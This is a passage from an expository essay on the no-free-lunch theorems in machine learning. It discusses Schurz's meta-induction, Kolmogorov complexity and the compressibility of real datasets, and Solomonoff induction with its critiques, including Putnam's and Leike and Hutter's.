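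The calculation for 100 million models holds only if the practitioner fixes the list before seeing the validation results. It also doesn't show whether any of the models is good. If the labels were coin tosses and the models' predictions were unrelated to one another, the best of the 100 million would get about 52% of the validation labels right but 50% of new ones, which is no better than guessing. The gap of about 2 points would still be within the bound.

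The most important condition is that future examples come from the same distribution as the validation set. Goldblum and colleagues discuss a case where this probably failed. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for the standard benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to test whether years of comparing models on the old test sets had led to overfitting. The best models kept nearly the same ranking but made more errors on the new images. Recht and colleagues thought small differences between the old and new images were the likely cause. The bound explains why choosing among many models did little harm, but it doesn't cover a change in the images.

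### Schurz's meta-induction

Gerhard Schurz wants to justify learning from experience without assuming that the future resembles the past. He starts from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's argument that induction is the best anyone can do, even if nobody can show that it is reliable. The argument's weakness is that nobody can rule out in advance that a clairvoyant might do better. Schurz therefore applies induction to the predictors themselves, a method he calls meta-induction. If a clairvoyant has the best record, one should follow the clairvoyant.

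In each round, N predictors each announce a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that breakfast will be tasty. The meta-inductivist sees these numbers and announces a weighted average of them. Everyone then incurs a loss, for example the distance between their number and the outcome, which is 1 for tasty and 0 for not tasty. A predictor's score for the round is 1 minus its loss, and its weight in the next round is e^(ηS), where S is its total score so far. The number η determines how strongly the weights respond to success. If the meta-inductivist knows the number of rounds T in advance, a good choice is η = √(8 ln N / T).

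With ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136. A predictor 10 points ahead of another then has about four times its weight, and one 50 points ahead has nearly 900 times.

Regret is how much worse a predictor has done than the best of its rivals on the same data. The meta-inductivist's regret per round is never more than

√(ln N / (2T)).

For N = 10 and T = 1,000, this limit is about 0.034, so if the best of the ten predictors scores 900 points, the meta-inductivist scores at least 866. Schurz gives a larger limit, 1.77 × √(ln N / T), for a version that can be used when the number of rounds is not known in advance. In the same example, this larger limit is about 0.085.

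The proof follows the total of all the weights:

1. Use e^(−ηL) as the weight of a predictor with total loss L. This gives the same average as before, because it multiplies every weight by the same number. At the start each weight is 1, so the total is N.
2. After T rounds, the total is at least as large as the weight of the best predictor, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that predictor's loss.
3. If the meta-inductivist loses ℓ in some round, the total after that round is at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times what it was before. This follows from an inequality of Hoeffding's, together with the condition that the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses.
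4. Multiplying over all rounds, the final total is at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is now the meta-inductivist's total loss. Comparing this with step 2 and taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

With the chosen η, each of the two terms on the right is about 17 in the example, so they total about 34 points over 1,000 rounds.

This formula is the same as the one for choosing from a finite class, but its proof does not assume that the events come from any distribution. The formula holds even when an opponent chooses the events to make the meta-inductivist fail.

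The averaging is essential because an opponent can easily exploit the simpler method of copying whichever predictor has the best record so far. Suppose one predictor always predicts "tasty" and another always predicts "not tasty", with ties going to the first. If each breakfast is the opposite of what the current leader predicts, the lead keeps changing and a learner that copies the leader is wrong every day, although each predictor is right half the time. On the same 1,000 breakfasts, the weighted average stays close to 1/2 and loses about 0.509 per round, compared with 0.5 for either predictor.

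Schurz then uses meta-induction to justify ordinary induction. Scientific methods have so far predicted better than astrology, prophecy and other rivals, so a meta-inductivist should keep favoring them. He claims this argument is not circular, because the mathematical justification of meta-induction does not depend on any track record.

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji objected with an example in the style of Goodman's "grue", a method that has always agreed with ordinary induction but will predict the opposite from tomorrow on. It has the same track record as ordinary induction, so it gets the same weight. Schurz replies that his claim concerns methods people have actually used, and no one has used this one. He also proves that a refined version of meta-induction can compete with methods that switch between a set of basic ones, as long as the switches become rare enough over time. But he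 accepts that if any number of switches is allowed, exactly as many of the resulting methods predict one outcome tomorrow as predict the other. This is the counting fact again, so track records cannot favor either outcome.

### Wolpert's reply and Schurz's answer

Wolpert replied that meta-induction is just another learner, since it predicts the next round from past events and the predictors' announcements. Averaged over all possible sequences, its expected loss is therefore 1/2, the same as for any other rule for combining predictors. Wolpert accepts the regret bound but classifies it as a head-to-head result, which concerns how far one method can fall behind another on the same sequence. In his view, such results give no reason to prefer a method under the usual forms of Bayesian decision theory.

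The two results are compatible. Suppose the ten predictors make definite predictions that are unrelated to one another. Averaged over all sequences of 1,000 events, the meta-inductivist scores 0.5 per round. The best of the ten, identified only afterward, averages about 0.524, because one of them is usually lucky. The average regret is about 0.024, which is within the limit of 0.034. On most sequences, then, the bound guarantees only a score not far below that of a lucky guesser.

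Wolpert also returns to cross-validation and anti-cross-validation, with the majority and minority rules as candidates. These rules always make opposite predictions, so the errors of the two methods add up to 1. Under some priors, anti-cross-validation does better than guessing, so cross-validation does worse than guessing under those priors. Wolpert concludes that, in this specific sense, a method like cross-validation is not guaranteed to succeed if any method does.

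Schurz answers that the meta-inductivist has no access to the successful method in this example. His theorem covers only accessible predictors, meaning those whose predictions and records the meta-inductivist can see. If anti-cross-validation joins the ten predictors as an eleventh, the limit on regret rises only from 0.034 to 0.035, and the meta-inductivist will do nearly as well as anti-cross-validation wherever that method is best. This answer works for any particular rival, but someone can always construct a new one outside the pool that does the opposite of the enlarged meta-inductivist. Schurz accepts this limit and considers methods that nobody can access irrelevant. Ebtekar and colleagues later develop this idea into a general bias toward accessible methods.

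Schurz also objects to averaging uniformly over all sequences. If events continue forever, the uniform distribution gives probability zero to the set of all sequences on which meta-induction beats the methods it dominates. There are uncountably many such sequences, and they are the ones where intelligent prediction has a chance, so he thinks it is unreasonable to rule them out from the start. For a limited number of rounds, he argues that meta-induction combines high scores on regular sequences with protection against large losses on irregular ones, and that this is worth a small regret. Wolpert's theorem does not contradict any of this, but preferring such a combination requires giving regular sequences more weight than they have in the uniform average.

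Wolpert also considers the guarantees quite weak when applied to actual science, because scientists compare only a few theories at a time and do not revise their choice after every new observation. Schurz points instead to meta-analysis, in which researchers combine the results of many studies, and to patients who weigh two doctors' opinions against each other.

### When every available predictor is bad

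The regret bound compares the meta-inductivist only with the predictors in the pool. If the best of ten predictors scores 500 points in 1,000 rounds, the bound guarantees the meta-inductivist only 466, which is worse than answering 1/2 every day. If all ten say "not tasty" every day and every breakfast is tasty, any weighted average of their predictions is also wrong every day, so the meta-inductivist scores zero and has no regret. Schurz says that meta-induction cannot succeed without competent candidates, and he recommends using it on top of the best pool one can find.

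Adding the opposite of each predictor to the pool would help in this extreme case. At least one of the 20 predictors would then score 500 or more, and the bound would guarantee about 461 points. The learner can do much better than guessing only if someone has put a predictor in the pool that suits the actual sequence of events.

A good record does not guarantee the next prediction either. Suppose one predictor is right for 1,000 rounds while the other nine are right only half the time. The meta-inductivist will soon give the first nearly all the weight, so if that predictor is then wrong for 100 rounds in a row, the meta-inductivist will be wrong in nearly all of them too. The bound still holds after 1,100 rounds, because that predictor still has the best total score.

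## Is real-world data simple?

A learner cannot get all of its inductive bias from past experience, so people often answer the no-free-lunch theorems by appealing to the nature of real-world problems. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real-world data is far simpler than we would expect if every target were equally likely, and that very different kinds of data are simple in similar ways. Testing this requires a measure of simplicity that applies to any kind of data.

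### Simplicity as program length

The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs x. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, compare these two strings:

0101010101

1001011100

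The first string is "01" repeated five times. The second looks like a record of ten coin tosses, and it is hard to describe without copying it out. With ten bits the difference hardly matters, because even a short program takes up more space than it saves. It becomes enormous with a million bits, where a few words of code can print "01" 500,000 times, but the shortest program for a million coin tosses almost certainly has to contain the tosses themselves. Switching programming languages changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount.

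No method can calculate K(x) for every string x. But compressing a file gives an upper bound on its complexity, which is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that restores it. So one can prove that a particular long string is simple, but not that it is complex.

### Almost every target is patternless

Simple strings are rare because there are so few short programs. Call a string of n bits compressible by k bits if some program of at most n − k bits outputs it. Programs are strings of bits too, so the number of programs that short is at most

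1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1.

Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ binary programs are at most n − k bits long, and each outputs at most one string. So less than a 2¹⁻ᵏ share of the 2ⁿ strings of length n can be compressed by k or more bits. For k = 20, this bound is about two in a million for any n.

If we list the labels of all the inputs in a fixed order, a target function with two labels is a string of bits. Suppose there are a million inputs. A target that compresses by 20 bits has barely any pattern, yet at most about two in a million targets compress that much. The share that compresses by 1%, or 10,000 bits, is at most about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. Wolpert's uniform average is therefore almost entirely over problems with no pattern.

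This also means that a learner can favor patterns while barely raising its average error on the other targets. Suppose a learner made no errors on any target that compresses by 20 bits or more. Its average off-training-set error over all targets would still be 1/2, so its average on the other targets would have to be higher, but only by about one part in a million.

### Text and speech compress well

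Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real datasets look like typical strings. They used bzip2, a standard compression program, to compress Amazon product reviews and LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings. They then shuffled the data at random and compressed it again.

| Dataset | Compressed size | Compressed size after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (text) | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
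| LibriSpeech (audio) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

If all datasets of the same size were equally likely, the probability of getting one that compresses as well as the reviews would have more than a billion zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. Shuffling changes only the order of the data, so the difference between the two columns comes from patterns in the order. These patterns more than halve the compressed size of the text but reduce that of the audio by only about 14%.

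The no-free-lunch theorems, however, are about labels. A collection of reviews could have very regular sentences and still have labels that nobody can predict from the text.

### How a classifier compresses labels

Suppose two people have the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other. With ten equally common categories, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the full list takes about 166,000 bits.

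The sender can save space by first sending a trained classifier that gives each category a probability. Both people run it on the photographs. Arithmetic coding then encodes each label in about log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability the classifier gave that label. A label given a probability of 90% takes 0.15 bits, while one given 1% takes 6.6 bits. The classifier can sometimes be wrong, as long as it is usually confident about the right label and rarely confident about a wrong one.

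The sender must also count the bits that describe the classifier. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 1.65 million weights on random labels. At 32 bits each, those weights take up about 53 million bits, more than 300 times as many as the uncompressed labels, so sending such a network would save nothing.

Goldblum and colleagues therefore used a method from Lotfi and colleagues (2022) that makes the networks compressible. During training, a few thousand adjustable numbers determine all the weights, and the method then stores these numbers at low precision. The code that rebuilds the network and decodes the labels takes about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits, which is roughly an eighth the size of the uncompressed CIFAR-10 labels.

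Even counting the network and the code, the compressed labels of both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, were much shorter than the plain lists. Goldblum and colleagues could therefore reject the hypothesis that the labels were uniformly random with extremely high confidence. A small saving would have been enough, because by the counting argument, random labels have a probability of less than 10⁻²⁹ of compressing by 100 bits, the space of about 30 CIFAR-10 labels.

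They also tried tables of data from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning datasets, and compressed the labels well in most of them. They first removed examples until every label was equally common. Without this step, labels could compress even if they had nothing to do with the inputs. For example, if each bowl of oatmeal is tasty with probability 0.9, regardless of its features, the labels take only about 0.47 bits each.

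### A no-free-lunch theorem about compression

Goldblum and colleagues turn the link between prediction and compression into a theorem, numbered 3.1 in their paper. Suppose a dataset has n inputs, and each gets a label drawn uniformly at random from C possible labels. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c).

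- CE(p) is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the classifier fits the n labels. It is the average of ln(1/q), where q is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
- ln C is the cross-entropy of a classifier that gives every label the same probability. For ten labels it is about 2.303.
- K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier.
- 2 log₂ K(p) is the cost of marking where the description of the classifier ends and the encoded labels begin.
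- log₂(1/δ) allows for the small chance that random labels happen to have a pattern.
- c is a small constant that depends on the programming language.

The terms in the last bracket hardly grow with the dataset if the size of the classifier is fixed, so dividing them by n makes them negligible once the dataset is large enough. Take a classifier with a 10,000-bit description, ten possible labels and δ = 0.01, and ignore c:

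| Number of random labels | Lowest possible cross-entropy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2.163 | 29% |
| 500,000 | 2.289 | 15% |
| 5,000,000 | 2.301 | 12% |

The proof uses the two results above. A classifier that fits the labels better than the theorem allows would give a short description of them. By the counting argument, random labels have a description that short with probability at most δ. The bound holds for every classifier at once, including one chosen after seeing the labels.

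This theorem concerns how well a classifier fits the dataset itself, whereas Wolpert's concerns inputs outside it. It is also consistent with the network that memorized 50,000 random labels, because with a description of 53 million bits, the lower limit on cross-entropy would rise above zero only after about 16 million photographs.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the structure shared by real datasets "nullifies the limitations" of the no-free-lunch theorems. Their measurements show that real labels aren't uniformly random, but as Wolpert points out, rejecting the uniform prior doesn't establish which other prior is right. It would be more useful to know what kind of structure real data has, and whether a learner can find it.

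### Patterns that no practical learner can find

Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program runs or how hard it is to discover. This matters for learning because a string with a short description may still be infeasible to predict. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. If it stretches a 256-bit seed into a billion bits, the output's complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of a short program. Yet if the generator is secure, no algorithm that runs in a feasible time can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist, though nobody has proved it.

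Finzi and colleagues therefore measure simplicity for a learner with limited computing time. They consider only programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimizes the program's length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data using it. They call the length of this program epiplexity, which measures the structure that the learner can extract. They call the number of bits needed to encode the data its time-bounded entropy, which measures the part that still looks random. They prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum entropy for learners that run in polynomial time.

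An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows that equally short programs can differ in how easily a model learns to predict their output. A row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step, and each cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Eight bits specify such a rule, so there are 256 of them. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from the row at the start. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and improved slowly but steadily on rule 54, which produces a mixture of randomness and recognizable moving shapes.

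They also measured real data, including web text, records of chess games and the small images of CIFAR-5M, by training networks with up to 160 million weights. In all three, structure made up a tiny fraction of the total information. Text had the most structure, followed by chess. The images had the most total information but the least structure. More than 99% of their information was random, such as exact pixel values. In larger-scale estimates, based on published trends in how network performance improves with size and data, language also had the most structure and images the least.

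By this measure, images are mostly noise with a little pattern. Their labels can still be predictable, because a classifier can ignore most of the noise. The estimates depend on neural networks, so any structure the networks miss counts as randomness.

### Do the laws of physics make data simple?

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) look to physics for the source of the patterns in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible grayscale images with a million pixels and 256 shades. An arbitrary rule for recognizing cats would need a separate probability for each image, far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. Networks with a few million weights can still recognize cats, so the rules that people care about must be very unusual.

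Lin and colleagues name three features of physical laws that reduce the number of parameters, and illustrate them with air pressures that a microphone records at n moments. We can write the logarithm of each recording's probability as a formula in the n pressures.

1. Physical formulas tend to be polynomials of low degree, usually between 2 and 4. If the formula here is quadratic, it has (n+1)(n+2)/2 coefficients, or 501,501 for 1,000 moments.
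2. Physical influences are local, meaning that things directly affect only what is next to them. If only neighboring moments interact, about 2n coefficients remain, or 2,000.
3. The laws are symmetric. If the same formula applies at every moment, only three coefficients remain.

Data also arises in stages. In their deliberately simple example, the choice between a cat and a dog determines the animal's shape and color, which determine an image. Further steps change the position and add a background. Each stage needs only a modest number of parameters, so the whole process does too. They prove that one can work back from the image to the animal one stage at a time without losing any further information. *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a 2025 thesis, likewise names locality and compositionality, the building of complex things from simpler parts, as the two main principles behind the success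 of deep learning.

These features make patterns more likely, but they don't guarantee that a learner can find them. Rule 30 is local and treats every cell alike, and its output comes from 48 simple steps, yet the language models could not predict it at all. Lin and colleagues prove that a function exists for undoing each stage, but not that it is easy to compute. They also admit that simplicity can disappear when we observe only some of the variables, or complicated functions of them, and that we have to check each application separately. For drawings, text and music, they offer only the reasonable expectation that these are more like the natural data that inspired them than like random functions.

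Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that "the world is simple" explains much. They consider it a strong metaphysical assumption, hard to believe in such a general form. It also invites circular reasoning, because anyone who infers that the world is simple from the success of machine learning cannot then use that simplicity to explain the success. The philosopher E. K. Chen proposes instead that we accept a preference for simple laws as a basic principle of reasoning, while granting that nobody can ultimately justify it.

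### Do people make data simple?

Sterkenburg and colleagues also consider whether the simplicity comes less from the world than from the people who collect data. People decide what to record, how to classify it and which records belong together, and these decisions may leave simple patterns in the data. They don't mean that people put the patterns in by hand, since an image classifier receives only pixel color values.

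People can easily tell the categories in CIFAR-10 apart by looking. If the labels instead recorded whether each photographer had pressed the shutter in an even or an odd second, the photographs would be just as simple, but probably no learner could predict the labels.

This explanation works less well for text from the internet, where the collectors mostly gather what others have written. Even for images, some of the simplicity surely comes from the world itself. Batterman and Woodward (2025), whom Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, argue that real photographs have specific statistical regularities because of facts about the things in them, and that deep networks are good at using these regularities. This claim is more modest and easier to test than the claim that the world is simple, but it has to be established for each kind of data.

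### From seen data to unseen data

All of these measurements concern data that somebody already has, which, as Ebtekar and colleagues note, does not logically restrict unseen data.

Assuming that the full dataset, including the unseen part, is compressible doesn't help much. Suppose a learner has seen a million labels, all "tasty", and 20 inputs remain. These can be labeled in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. A short program can print "tasty" a million times followed by any 20 labels written into it, so each of these completions gives a list of 1,000,020 labels that compresses to perhaps a few hundred bits. All of these lists are extremely simple by the standard of the experiments above, and in half of them the next label is "not tasty".

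To predict "tasty", the learner needs the stronger assumption that shorter descriptions are more probable even when they are only a few bits shorter. Alternatively, it could assume that the 20 remaining inputs are a random sample from the full list, in which case their labels are very probably "tasty" too. This second assumption is about how somebody chose the inputs, not about simplicity. It is reasonable for photographs held back at random from a collection, but much less so for photographs taken next year with a different camera.

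Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure their observations hold for all datasets, because nobody can mathematically prove facts about the distribution of real-world datasets.

### Which datasets do people study?

The datasets in these experiments may also be unusually simple. Researchers tend to collect and share data in which they expect to find a pattern, and a prediction task on which every method fails is unlikely to become a popular benchmark. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 possible tasks have a pattern that current learners can find, and people publish only those 50. Every published dataset would then be compressible, even though current learners would find no pattern in 95% of the possible tasks.

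A lot of real data looks random, including lottery numbers, passwords and encrypted messages. So does the 393.2 MB file that bzip2 made from the Amazon reviews, which would hardly shrink if compressed again. People rarely train a classifier on such data, except to check that it fails.

*Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) makes a similar concession about locality. It claims only that local methods are good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution, not that physics makes every question about the world local. There seems to be little direct evidence on how strongly people in machine learning favor tasks they expect to work. One could measure this by choosing prediction tasks without regard to that expectation, for example by picking columns at random from large tables and trying to predict each from the others.

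Selection matters more to someone applying a learner to an untried kind of question than to a practitioner whose next problem will come from the same source as the published ones. Whatever made the published problems predictable will probably apply to the practitioner's next problem too.

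## Does preferring short programs make a learner work everywhere?

A learner that expects simple patterns needs a rule for how strongly to prefer them. In 1964, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed one that covers every pattern a computer can produce. His method, called Solomonoff induction, gives every program a weight, which halves with each extra bit of length. Goldblum and colleagues write that universal learners of this kind cast doubt on the broader message of the no-free-lunch theorems.

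### A weighted mixture of programs

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence one item at a time. Suppose a diner writes down 1 for each tasty breakfast and 0 for each bad one. Every morning, before the diner eats, a predictor gives each outcome a probability. If it gave the actual outcome probability r, its log loss is log₂(1/r) bits, the same formula as for the length of a compressed label. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 gives no loss. Adding log losses corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so a predictor that gives the whole record x the probability μ(x) has a total loss of log₂(1/μ(x)) bits.

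The construction has three steps:

1. List all the programs μ₁, μ₂, … that make such predictions, in a code where no program is the beginning of another.
2. Give a program of L bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ. This is the probability that a series of coin tosses begins with that program. No series can begin with two of the programs, so the weights add up to at most 1.
3. Give the record x the probability ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …, where w₁, w₂, … are the weights. The probability that the next breakfast is tasty is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is the record x followed by a 1.

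The weights are a universal prior, and the third step is Bayes' rule.

The main guarantee takes one line to prove. Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x) for any program i, and taking logarithms gives

log₂(1/ξ(x)) − log₂(1/μᵢ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ).

The left side is the mixture's regret against program i. A 100-bit program has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the regret against it is at most 100 bits, however many breakfasts there are. After a billion breakfasts, that averages at most a ten-millionth of a bit per breakfast. By contrast, the limit on the total regret of Schurz's meta-inductivist grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

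A mixture of two programs shows how the loss builds up. Suppose "every breakfast is tasty" has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, and a program that always answers 1/2 has the rest. If every breakfast is in fact tasty, the mixture does this:

| Tasty breakfasts so far | Probability of another | Total loss so far, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5005 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.515 | 4.96 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 9.00 |
| 20 | 0.9995 | 9.999 |
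| 1,000 | 1.000 | 10.00 |

The mixture pays almost the full 10 bits in the first 20 days and practically nothing afterward.

The guarantee also limits how many mistakes the mixture can make. Whenever the mixture gives the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 or less, it loses at least 1 bit. So if some 100-bit program predicts every breakfast correctly and with certainty, the mixture can favor the wrong outcome at most 100 times.

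This is compatible with Wolpert's theorem. Every predictor's loss, averaged over all 2ⁿ records of n breakfasts, is at least n bits, which is the loss from answering 1/2 every day. The mixture has a much lower loss on the few records with short programs, but this requires a slightly higher loss on the rest. The shortest program that prints a typical record is about as long as the record, so the bound allows a mistake every day.

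### How big is the free lunch?

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, replaced the uniform prior with the universal prior in Wolpert's setting, where the learner gets no feedback on its predictions. Their first result is that if the learner has seen the labels of all but k of the 2ⁿ inputs, and n is large enough, some learner has an expected off-training-set error below 1/2.

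The proof uses a simple learner that predicts the remaining bowls are tasty if every bowl so far was tasty. Otherwise, it gives all the unseen bowls the same label, choosing the one with the lower expected error, which is at most 1/2. The target "every bowl is tasty" has a short program, so its prior probability stays above some fixed number δ however many bowls there are. The few other targets that fit an all-tasty training set become less probable as n grows. The learner's expected error is therefore at most about (1 − δ)/2.

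If the program for "every bowl is tasty" is 20 bits long, δ is about one in a million, and the proof guarantees an error of about 0.4999995. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". A better learner may have a lower error, but they doubt that even the best learner would do well under this prior without well-chosen training data.

Their second result is more useful. The learner picks the simplest function that fits the training data, and the training inputs are chosen by coin tosses. Let K be the complexity of the target, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the labels from the inputs. If the training set is large but only a small part of all the inputs, and the list of inputs is simple, the off-training-set error is at most about 2K divided by the number of training examples.

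To prove this, suppose the learner's function and the target disagree on many inputs. None of those inputs was in the training set, because the two functions agree on every training input. Anyone who knows both functions therefore knows that the coin tosses left those inputs out. But two programs of K bits each can contain at most about 2K bits of information about a series of coin tosses, so the functions cannot disagree on many inputs.

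Suppose there are a million inputs, the training set contains a tenth of them, and the target has a complexity of 100 bits. Learning that a particular input was left out gives log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15, bits of information. So 200 bits allow about 1,300 disagreements with the target among the 900,000 unseen inputs, an error rate of about 0.15%.

The exact bound also contains constants, which Lattimore and Hutter estimate at 100 to 500 bits each. If each constant is 500 bits, the limit on the error rises to about 1%. With only 10,000 inputs and 1,000 training examples, the same constants push the limit above 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

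The random choice of training inputs is essential. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the inputs are the sixteen four-digit binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, and the label is the first digit. If the training set is the first eight, every label in it is 0. The simplest function that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. A random training set would very probably include both labels, and the learner would find the right rule.

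Lattimore and Hutter accept that they still assume something about the target. They call the assumption universal because, in their view, it favors no type of structured problem over another. Critics dispute this and also object that nobody can use the method.

### Putnam's cook

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because its exact mixture depends on which programs will eventually produce another prediction and which will run forever without one. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case.

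In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument to prove that no universal method of induction can be computable, if "universal" means that it eventually detects every computable pattern. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who had been trying to build a formal logic of induction.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. It reuses the cook who always did the opposite of what a learner predicted, but the cook now makes whichever kind of breakfast the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. Any computable predictor therefore loses at least 1 bit every day on a pattern that another program predicts perfectly.

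Suppose the predictor's program is 10,000 bits long and the cook's program is 100 bits longer. After a million breakfasts, the predictor has lost at least a million bits, while Solomonoff induction would have lost at most 10,100. No program can compute Solomonoff induction's predictions, so a cook who follows a program cannot defeat it in this way.

Putnam's argument seems to place the ideal predictor outside the class of predictors it is compared with. Leonid Levin tried to avoid this by allowing predictors whose probabilities a computer can only approximate, through estimates that rise toward the true value. A mixture of all such predictors also belongs to that class.

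Sterkenburg objects that this works for the probabilities of whole records, but not for predictions. A prediction is the ratio ξ(x1)/ξ(x). The estimates of ξ(x1) and ξ(x) can only rise as the computer keeps running, but their ratio may rise or fall, so nobody can tell how close the current ratio is to its final value. A person who needs a prediction before breakfast has to stop the computer at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the procedure is a computable predictor, and some cook can defeat it. If no program can make that decision, no program can carry out the method.

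Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually reply that it is an ideal to approximate. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs side by side and gives those that start with the same n bits a combined 2⁻ⁿ share of the computing time. It can compete with any program that is both short and fast, but competing with a 100-bit program may take about 10³⁰ times as long as running that program.

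Sterkenburg argues that every computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction if one picks a suitable programming language and time limit, so the advice to approximate it rules out none of them. He adds that every approximation loses the ability to learn all computable patterns, which was the reason for choosing Solomonoff induction as the ideal. He thinks the advice amounts to considering as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether the math was needed to reach that conclusion.

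His criticism applies to using the ideal as a guide for choosing between practical learners. Knowing the limit of what a learner could achieve with unlimited computing time can still be useful, as long as the choice of programming language doesn't change that limit very much.

### Short in which language?

A pattern with a short program in one language may need a long one in another, but the length of an interpreter limits the difference. Suppose an interpreter written in language A can run any program in language B and is c bits long. Then any B program of L bits has an equivalent A program of L + c bits. This is the invariance theorem, and c is the invariance constant. Switching from B to A therefore adds at most c bits to the length of any pattern's shortest program, and so to the bound on regret.

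If c is 5,000 bits, the switch adds an average of at most 0.005 bits of loss per prediction over a million predictions. Over the first 5,000, it can add a full bit per prediction, which is as bad as having no guarantee.

Sterkenburg points out that the order of choices matters. If we fix two languages and then collect more and more data, the difference between them becomes negligible per observation. But for any fixed data, we can choose languages that make the difference as large as we like. For the three observations in the nineteen-number example, someone could design a language that expresses the cubic in one symbol and f(x) = x in a thousand.

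Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it is easy to build a universal prior that behaves badly. Mixing a universal prior with almost any other prior that a computer can handle produces another universal prior, no matter how small the original's share is.

For example, suppose we give Solomonoff's mixture a share of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and give nearly all the rest to the uniform prior, under which each breakfast has a 50% chance of being tasty, independent of the others. If "every breakfast is tasty" had a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ within Solomonoff's mixture, it now has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰. After 1,000 tasty breakfasts in a row, the uniform prior is still about 1,000 times as probable as "every breakfast is tasty", and the learner assigns a 50.05% chance to the next breakfast being tasty. After 1,020, it assigns a 99.95% chance.

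This learner has the same kind of guarantee as any other universal learner, but its regret bound is 1,000 bits larger. For about the first 1,000 breakfasts, or nearly three years, it behaves almost identically to a learner with the uniform prior, which learns nothing.

A predictor eventually recovers from a bad prior because the outcomes arrive whatever it predicts, but an agent that chooses actions may never recover. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. They build a "dogmatic" prior, which gives a high probability to a world where the agent never receives reward again if it departs even once from some fixed rule of behavior. The agent follows the rule as long as it expects the rule to bring more than a tiny reward, so it never finds out that the punishment isn't real.

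Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each correct prediction of a binary sequence, and the rule makes it right every third time. The agent then does worse than random guessing. The language behind this prior does not look very strange by the usual measure. If the agent obeys the rule whenever it expects an average reward above 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, a program from the original language needs only about 10 extra bits in the new one.

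A natural choice of language would solve the problem, but nobody has found an argument for one. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller. He imagined jumping at random between languages, with jumps more likely where the interpreter is short, and looked for the long-run proportion of time spent in each language, but no stable set of proportions exists. Another idea is to allow only languages with short interpreters in some reference language, but someone must still choose the reference language.

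In practice, the differences between the languages that programmers use may be small enough to ignore. Lattimore and Hutter expect the choice among such natural programming languages to stop mattering in examples like theirs once there are more than about 1,000 inputs. This is plausible, but restricting the choice to "natural" languages is itself an inductive bias that the theory does not supply.

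### Every preference can be called simplicity

A prior can also be converted into code lengths. For any prior, there is a code that gives an object of probability P a codeword of log₂(1/P) bits, rounded up, so the most probable objects have the shortest codewords.

Suppose a diner is for some reason half convinced that the menu of the eight bowls is TNNTNTTN, and considers the other 255 menus equally likely. In the code that matches these beliefs, the favorite menu takes 1 bit and each of the others takes 9. The diner can claim to be following Occam's razor, because the favorite menu has the shortest code. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that "simplicity" seems to be a catch-all term for any preference people have.

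Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity contributes anything to Solomonoff's theory. The regret bound, like the Occam bound, holds for any positive weights, whether or not they favor short programs.

There are infinitely many programs, so nearly all the long ones must have tiny weights. This is a very weak form of Occam's razor because it doesn't specify which programs to favor, and in a small problem that choice determines all the predictions.

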